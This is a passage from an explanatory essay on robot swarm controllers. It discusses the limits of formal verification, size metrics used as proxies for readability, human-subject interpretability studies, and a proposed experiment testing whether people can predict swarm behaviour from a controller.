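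### What the guarantee rests on

A proof applies to the model, and a small change in the model can reverse the result. The two robots running the alpha algorithm kept finding each other when they moved at the same time. When Dixon and colleagues kept the same controller and grid but made the robots take turns, one robot had to wait before it could react to losing contact, and both could end up driving south forever, out of range of each other.

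The researchers had expected it to be more realistic if the robots moved at different times. They chose simultaneous movement because real robots drive at almost the same speed and check their contact several times per step. This is a good reason, but it depends on knowledge of the physical robots that the controller doesn't contain.

The grid model also assumes that a radio works perfectly within its range and not at all beyond it. More realistic motion makes checking harder. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) uses a model that combines continuous change with sudden switches. It reports that checks succeeded for one and two robots but did not finish within 60 seconds for three.

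Engineers can test a counterexample by replaying it in a simulator or on real robots. They can't directly test a proof that a property always holds in the same way, because if the model leaves out an effect, so does every run the software checked. In a 2015 talk, *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms*, Dixon presents verification as an aid to design, not a replacement for experiments with robots.

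Physical contact is one such effect. In the grid model, a blocked robot steps aside or stays still, and robots never push each other. Checking the four-number gathering controller in such a model could therefore miss both the back-to-back deadlock and the wheel slip that ends it on real e-pucks.

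## Measuring readability with size counts and tests on people

A model checker can work through a program that no person could follow, so a verified controller is not necessarily a readable one. Researchers who call a controller readable usually support the claim by counting its parts:

| Count | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes or rules | Length of the whole program | Some parts may never run |
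| Depth | Longest path from the first question to an action | Most paths may be much shorter |
| States | Number of boxes in the diagram | A box can contain a neural network |
| Transitions | Number of arrows in the diagram | The conditions on the arrows vary in difficulty |
| Operations per decision | Work needed for one set of readings | People find some operations much harder than others |

For example, the evolved frisbee-pushing tree had 15 times as many nodes before Jones simplified it, although both versions made the robots do the same thing.

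Two controllers can have equal counts and still differ greatly in difficulty:

```
controller A                     controller B

x = P − L                        m = P − m
if x > 0.3   spin right          if m > 0.3   spin right
otherwise    drive straight      otherwise    drive straight
```

Controllers A and B each have one subtraction, one comparison, one variable and two actions. A reader can predict controller A's next action from the current readings. If P is 0.4 and the light is straight ahead, x is 0.4 and the robot spins. In controller B, the *m* on the right is its value from the previous step. If *m* starts at 0 and P stays at 0.4, *m* alternates between 0.4 and 0, so the robot spins every other step. If *m* starts at 0.2, it stays at 0.2 and the robot never spins. To predict controller B's next action, a reader also needs the previous value of *m*, which depends on every earlier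 reading.

Different counts can also rank the same controllers differently. A decision tree with 127 questions in seven levels is far longer than the light-seeking robot's six-number network, but each decision takes seven comparisons in the tree and eight arithmetic operations in the network. If the 127 questions formed a single chain, some decisions would take 127 comparisons.

### Counting boxes and arrows

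Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, wrote both kinds of controller for a robot arm on wheels that fetches cubes. The robot behaved much the same with either one, so they compared the diagrams:

| Task | All elements, tree | All elements, state machine | Active elements, tree | Active elements, state machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
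| Fetch one cube | 27 | 24 | 14 | 24 |
| Same, with recharging | 35 | 32 | 18 | 32 |
| Same, with recharging and docking | 41 | 38 | 21 | 38 |
| Find and fetch five cubes, then dock | 153 | 114 | 77 | 114 |
| Same, with recharging | 159 | 140 | 80 | 140 |

The tree is larger by the first count and smaller by the second, which covers only "active" elements, the ones an engineer can edit. These include a state machine's arrows but not the lines that connect a tree's nodes. Leaving out the lines is reasonable because a line only shows a node's parent, whereas an arrow also has a condition. But people could dispute this choice, and it determines which representation counts as smaller.

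In the clearest result, adding the recharging behavior to the five-cube controller took 6 changes in the tree and 26 in the state machine, because every state needed an arrow to the new one. This is a good reason to use trees for large controllers that engineers will keep changing, but it does not show that trees are easier to understand.

Iovino and colleagues did not test the diagrams on readers, and they acknowledge that readability is hard to quantify and often subjective. They expect operators to need more training for trees than for state machines. In a state machine, the arrows out of a state show everything that can happen next, whereas a tree can jump to another branch at any tick. However, a reader can collapse a whole branch of a large tree into a single box.

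They also calculated each controller's cyclomatic complexity, a measure of modularity. It was 92 for the largest state machine and 1 for every tree, although the trees ranged from 14 to 80 nodes, so it can't help anyone judge which tree is harder to read.

### What it means to simulate a controller

Size counts are a substitute for measuring simulatability directly. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, sets a strict standard under which a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton suggests there may be two versions of simulatability, one depending on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for a single output.

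What counts as a reasonable time is subjective, but only within the limits of human ability. Lipton therefore argues that no type of model is readable in itself. A long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe tasks for participants. In forward simulation, a person gets an explanation and an input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also gets the output and says what would have to change to produce a different one. For the light-seeking behavior tree, a forward question might be what the robot does when P is 0.4 and the light is fully to the left (it curves sharply left). A counterfactual question might be what would make it spin right instead (any P above 0.5). *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) uses a variant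 in which the experimenter changes the input and the participant predicts the new output, which is easier to run with many people.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also distinguish evaluations by how realistic they are. The most realistic ones observe experts doing their own work, such as an engineer deciding whether to approve a controller. Less demanding ones give laypeople a simplified task, and the least demanding use a formal measure and no participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider formal measures most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the measure, or the type of model, is a good choice. No such experiments have tested the counts of boxes and arrows.

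### Scores without readers

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measured stand-ins for both of Lipton's versions. They trained about 40,000 small controllers to imitate neural networks on classic control problems, simulated robots and Atari games. The controllers were linear formulas, small neural networks, decision trees and oblique trees, whose questions combine several readings, such as "is 0.6·L − 1.2·P > 0?".

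Kohler and colleagues rewrote the controllers as plain Python, with every operation spelled out in order. They measured how long each program took to choose an action and how many bytes it occupied. Without the rewriting, controllers of the same type got almost the same scores even when their numbers of parameters were very different.

Trees did better than neural networks on time, but a network could do better on size than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No form offered the best balance of simplicity and performance on every task. For instance, a neural network offered the best balance for landing a simulated spacecraft, while a tree did for Pong.

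Kohler and colleagues report that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies. But the studies they cite compared broad types of model, and nobody tried to read the 40,000 controllers. Computing time can also differ from human effort, because a computer multiplies a reading by 30.83 almost as fast as it compares two numbers, while a person takes much longer to multiply. Controllers A and B would get the same size score and practically the same time score, although B is much harder to predict.

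Such measures are still useful inside an automatic search, which may have to score thousands of candidates, too many to test each one on people. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) builds a readability measure for evolved formulas from people's answers to a survey. The survey used multiple-choice questions about the output of formulas and about how a formula behaves as one variable changes.

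### What slows readers down

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested which kinds of complexity make if-then rules harder to use. The rules predicted which foods or medicines would suit a fictional alien, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to choose a suitable food or medicine, check a suggested one, or say whether a change in the alien's situation would change the answer.

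The researchers recruited 900 people online and analyzed the results of 367. Nearly all the others had failed the practice questions, though many were probably rushing to get paid. In the rules, certain combinations of conditions, such as "windy or snowing", came up repeatedly. Lage and colleagues call these cognitive chunks, and they slowed people down the most:

| Addition to the rules | Extra time for a correct answer |
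|---|---|
| One more cognitive chunk | About 6 seconds |
| One more term in each rule's output | About 2 seconds |
| One more line | About 1 second |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1 to 2 seconds, not statistically significant |

Participants were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out each combination every time than when they gave it a name and defined it separately. Lage and colleagues note that one might have expected the opposite. Complexity had no clear effect on accuracy, probably because participants were told to put accuracy ahead of speed. Questions about a changed situation took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simple predictions, and participants got more of them wrong.

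Robot controllers contain many named combinations, such as AutoMoDe's "phototaxis" or the "MoveTowards" behavior that Neupane and Goodrich assembled from smaller ones. Someone who reads a controller only once may work faster if short definitions are written out in full wherever they apply. But the participants had to learn new definitions for each question, while an engineer who often reads AutoMoDe's machines has to learn the same twelve parts only once. Some definitions, such as a routine for avoiding collisions, are also too long to repeat in full. The aliens' rules had no memory, so the experiment can't show how much time a variable like m would add.

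### Clear formulas and missed mistakes

People who can predict what a model will do may still fail to notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with the help of a formula. In the main comparisons, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, and some could also see the formula, which used either two or eight features of the apartment.

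Participants who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting its output, while those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, behind even those who saw no formula. Showing people a model's formula can therefore make the model harder to predict if the formula has too much detail.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In three of the experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted them from the odd apartment. The difference disappeared when a message warned participants that the apartment was unusual. It also did not occur in the remaining experiment, in which people estimated the price of every apartment before seeing the formula or its predictions.

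A person checking a behavior tree could make a similar mistake by following each branch correctly but forgetting that the "obstacle" may be another robot. The study tested laypeople on apartment prices, so its result may not apply to robot control, but the remedy takes little effort. Before opening a controller, reviewers could write down what they expect the robots to do and which situations might be unusual.

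The experiments also show a benefit of reading the formula. The researchers came up with the overpriced apartment by noticing how much the formula added for a bathroom. They were looking for a way to make it fail, whereas the participants were trying to estimate prices.

### Predicting what an agent will do

Few experiments ask people to read a controller and predict its actions. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people used a decision tree, a program or one of two text descriptions to predict what an agent would do. They rated one of the descriptions as more useful than the tree or the program, but people did not necessarily predict well with the form they preferred. People with little computer science experience also predicted better with this description than with the tree or the program. Among people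 with more experience, the description had a smaller advantage over the program in the usefulness ratings. A form that works well for volunteers may therefore not be the best for the engineers who approve a controller.

Readability also depends on the task. Lage and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred decision trees to tables in games, and another in which people preferred tables for credit scoring and were more accurate with them.

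*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) includes a small test with a driving robot. Participants saw the robot's camera image and some logical rules extracted from its neural network, then chose which of two steering angles would come next. They always did better than chance, but that alone doesn't prove that the rules helped, because participants could also have used bends in the road to predict the steering.

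In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants read explanations of two agents that clear rubble and rescue victims together, and predicted an agent's next move. Using two agents comes closer to testing a group, but someone could predict every move correctly without knowing how many victims the pair would rescue.

Much of the difficulty comes from the number of steps. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), people predicted what a system would recommend to a group of users. A single prediction took about 50 seconds. Counterfactual questions, which required several predictions in a row, took almost two minutes, and people got more of them wrong.

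A swarm of 20 robots makes 24,000 decisions in two minutes. At one second per decision, a reader would need 6 hours and 40 minutes to work through them, not counting the time to calculate what each robot senses. By Lipton's standard, a swarm is therefore not simulatable even when its controller is. To predict what the group will do, a reader needs a method that doesn't require working through every decision.

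### Shortcuts from one robot to many

Research on explanations offers little help with such shortcuts. Milani and colleagues surveyed only methods for explaining a single agent. Research on science education is more useful because students also have to connect simple individuals with the patterns they form.

Wilensky and Resnick (1999) argue in *Thinking in Levels* that many deep misunderstandings come from confusing these levels or slipping from one to the other. For example, Levy and Wilensky explain that a traffic jam is a wave in the density of cars that moves backward. Someone who slips between levels might expect it to move forward because the cars do. Similarly, clusters of e-pucks running the four-number controller creep toward each other, even though no robot ever drives toward another.

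*Family Conversations About Heat and Temperature* summarizes a related mistake described by the psychologist Michelene Chi and colleagues. People often treat an emergent process as a direct causal one, in which distinct parts act one after another, as when a heart pumps blood. In an emergent process such as the mixing of two liquids, countless particles interact at the same time and none directs the rest. Someone who made this mistake about the four robots on the slope might look for the one that assigns the jobs.

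Levy and Wilensky also examine a "mid level" of reasoning, between the individual and the whole. Swarm researchers use it too. Jones and colleagues learned how the frisbee pushing worked by studying two robots side by side. But studying a pair can also mislead, because the controller that Steinberg and Solovey proved would always bring two robots together can leave four robots in two separate pairs.

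People may not notice that their shortcut has failed, because they tend to overrate how well they understand mechanisms. In experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. After writing step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, they rated their understanding lower. Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures.

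According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people may confuse knowing what a device is for with knowing how its parts produce the result. A comment such as "join the group" in a controller could encourage this confusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they know something because they could easily get it from a search engine or an AI. An engineer might therefore feel more confident because a language model has supplied an explanation, even a shallow one.

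A readable controller could make such overconfidence worse if readers assume that understanding one robot means they understand the group. The mistaken proof about two gathering robots is consistent with this idea, but it is a single case that became known because it was wrong, so it can't show how often experts make such mistakes.

### A reading test for swarms

An experiment could measure how well people predict a robot group's behavior from its controller. A brief literature search found no such experiment, but it did not cover research on explainable swarms, where one may exist.

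Other studies have tested how people supervise or control swarms. In *From One to Many* (2024), participants sat next to a small arena and used a single button to try to keep robots from leaving it. The number of moving robots varied from 1 to 15. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) used online games, including one in which players used different numbers of simulated robots to push an object through a maze. There seemed to be a best number of robots for the maze, and players got faster with practice. Both studies show that researchers can vary group size within one experiment, though neither tested what people can learn by reading a controller.

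A reading test could use the basic design of the apartment experiments, in which only the presentation varied. Researchers would write the same controller as a state machine, a behavior tree, a list of rules and ordinary code. Before testing people, they would have to check that all four versions choose the same action in every situation. The four light-seeking controllers would fail this check because they act differently when P is 0.4. If the versions match, any difference in people's predictions of the swarm's behavior comes from the form.

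All participants would get a description of the task, the robots' speed and sensors, the arena and the number of robots. Otherwise, a wrong answer might only mean that they lacked information. They would then split into four groups:

| Group | What participants also get |
|---|---|
| Readers | The controller |
| Watchers | Simulations with 10 robots |
| Readers and watchers | Both |
| Baseline | Nothing |

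The test needs a baseline group because anyone who hears that the robots are supposed to gather can guess that they will. For the same reason, it should include controllers that don't work. The watchers must predict what happens with other numbers of robots, because otherwise they could just report what they saw. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) takes a similar approach with single robots. Its participants watch demonstrations and then predict the best path in a new environment, and one group also explains its reasoning in writing.

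The clustering controller with the states WALK and WAIT would make a good test question. If half the robots are waiting at the start, how many will be waiting after ten minutes in groups of 4, 8 and 20? The Markov chain predicts almost certainly none in the groups of 4 and 8, and about 15 in the group of 20. The watchers see ten robots, whose cluster lasts only about two minutes on average, so they might wrongly expect the cluster to disappear with 20 robots too. Readers could get all three answers right by working out whether each waiting robot attracts a replacement before it leaves. The final scoring should use simulations of the actual arena, because the chain assumes that the robots are well mixed.

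Participants would also state how confident they are in each answer. Answers they are 80% sure of should be right about 80% of the time. Suppose readers are 90% confident in their answers about both one robot and the group, but are right 95% of the time about the robot and 50% of the time about the group. They would have understood the controller but greatly overestimated how much they could infer from it about the swarm. Researchers could also ask participants to rate their understanding before and after explaining how the group's behavior arises, as Rozenblit and Keil asked people to do for zippers.

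The experiment would be large but feasible. If 60% of the baseline group and 75% of the readers would answer a question correctly, researchers would need about 150 people per group, or 600 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If only two in five people passed the practice questions, as in the experiment with the aliens, researchers would have to recruit about 1,500. Comparing the four forms with each other would take even more people. Finding that many swarm engineers would be impossible, so a test with experts would have to use fewer participants and ask each of them many questions.

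Engineers can usually run simulations as well as read the controller, so another version of the test could give everyone a simulator and a limited number of runs. The researchers would choose a controller with a hidden failure, such as the tree whose robots form a ring around the edge of the black patch. They would count how many runs people need to find the failure when they can read the controller and when they can't.
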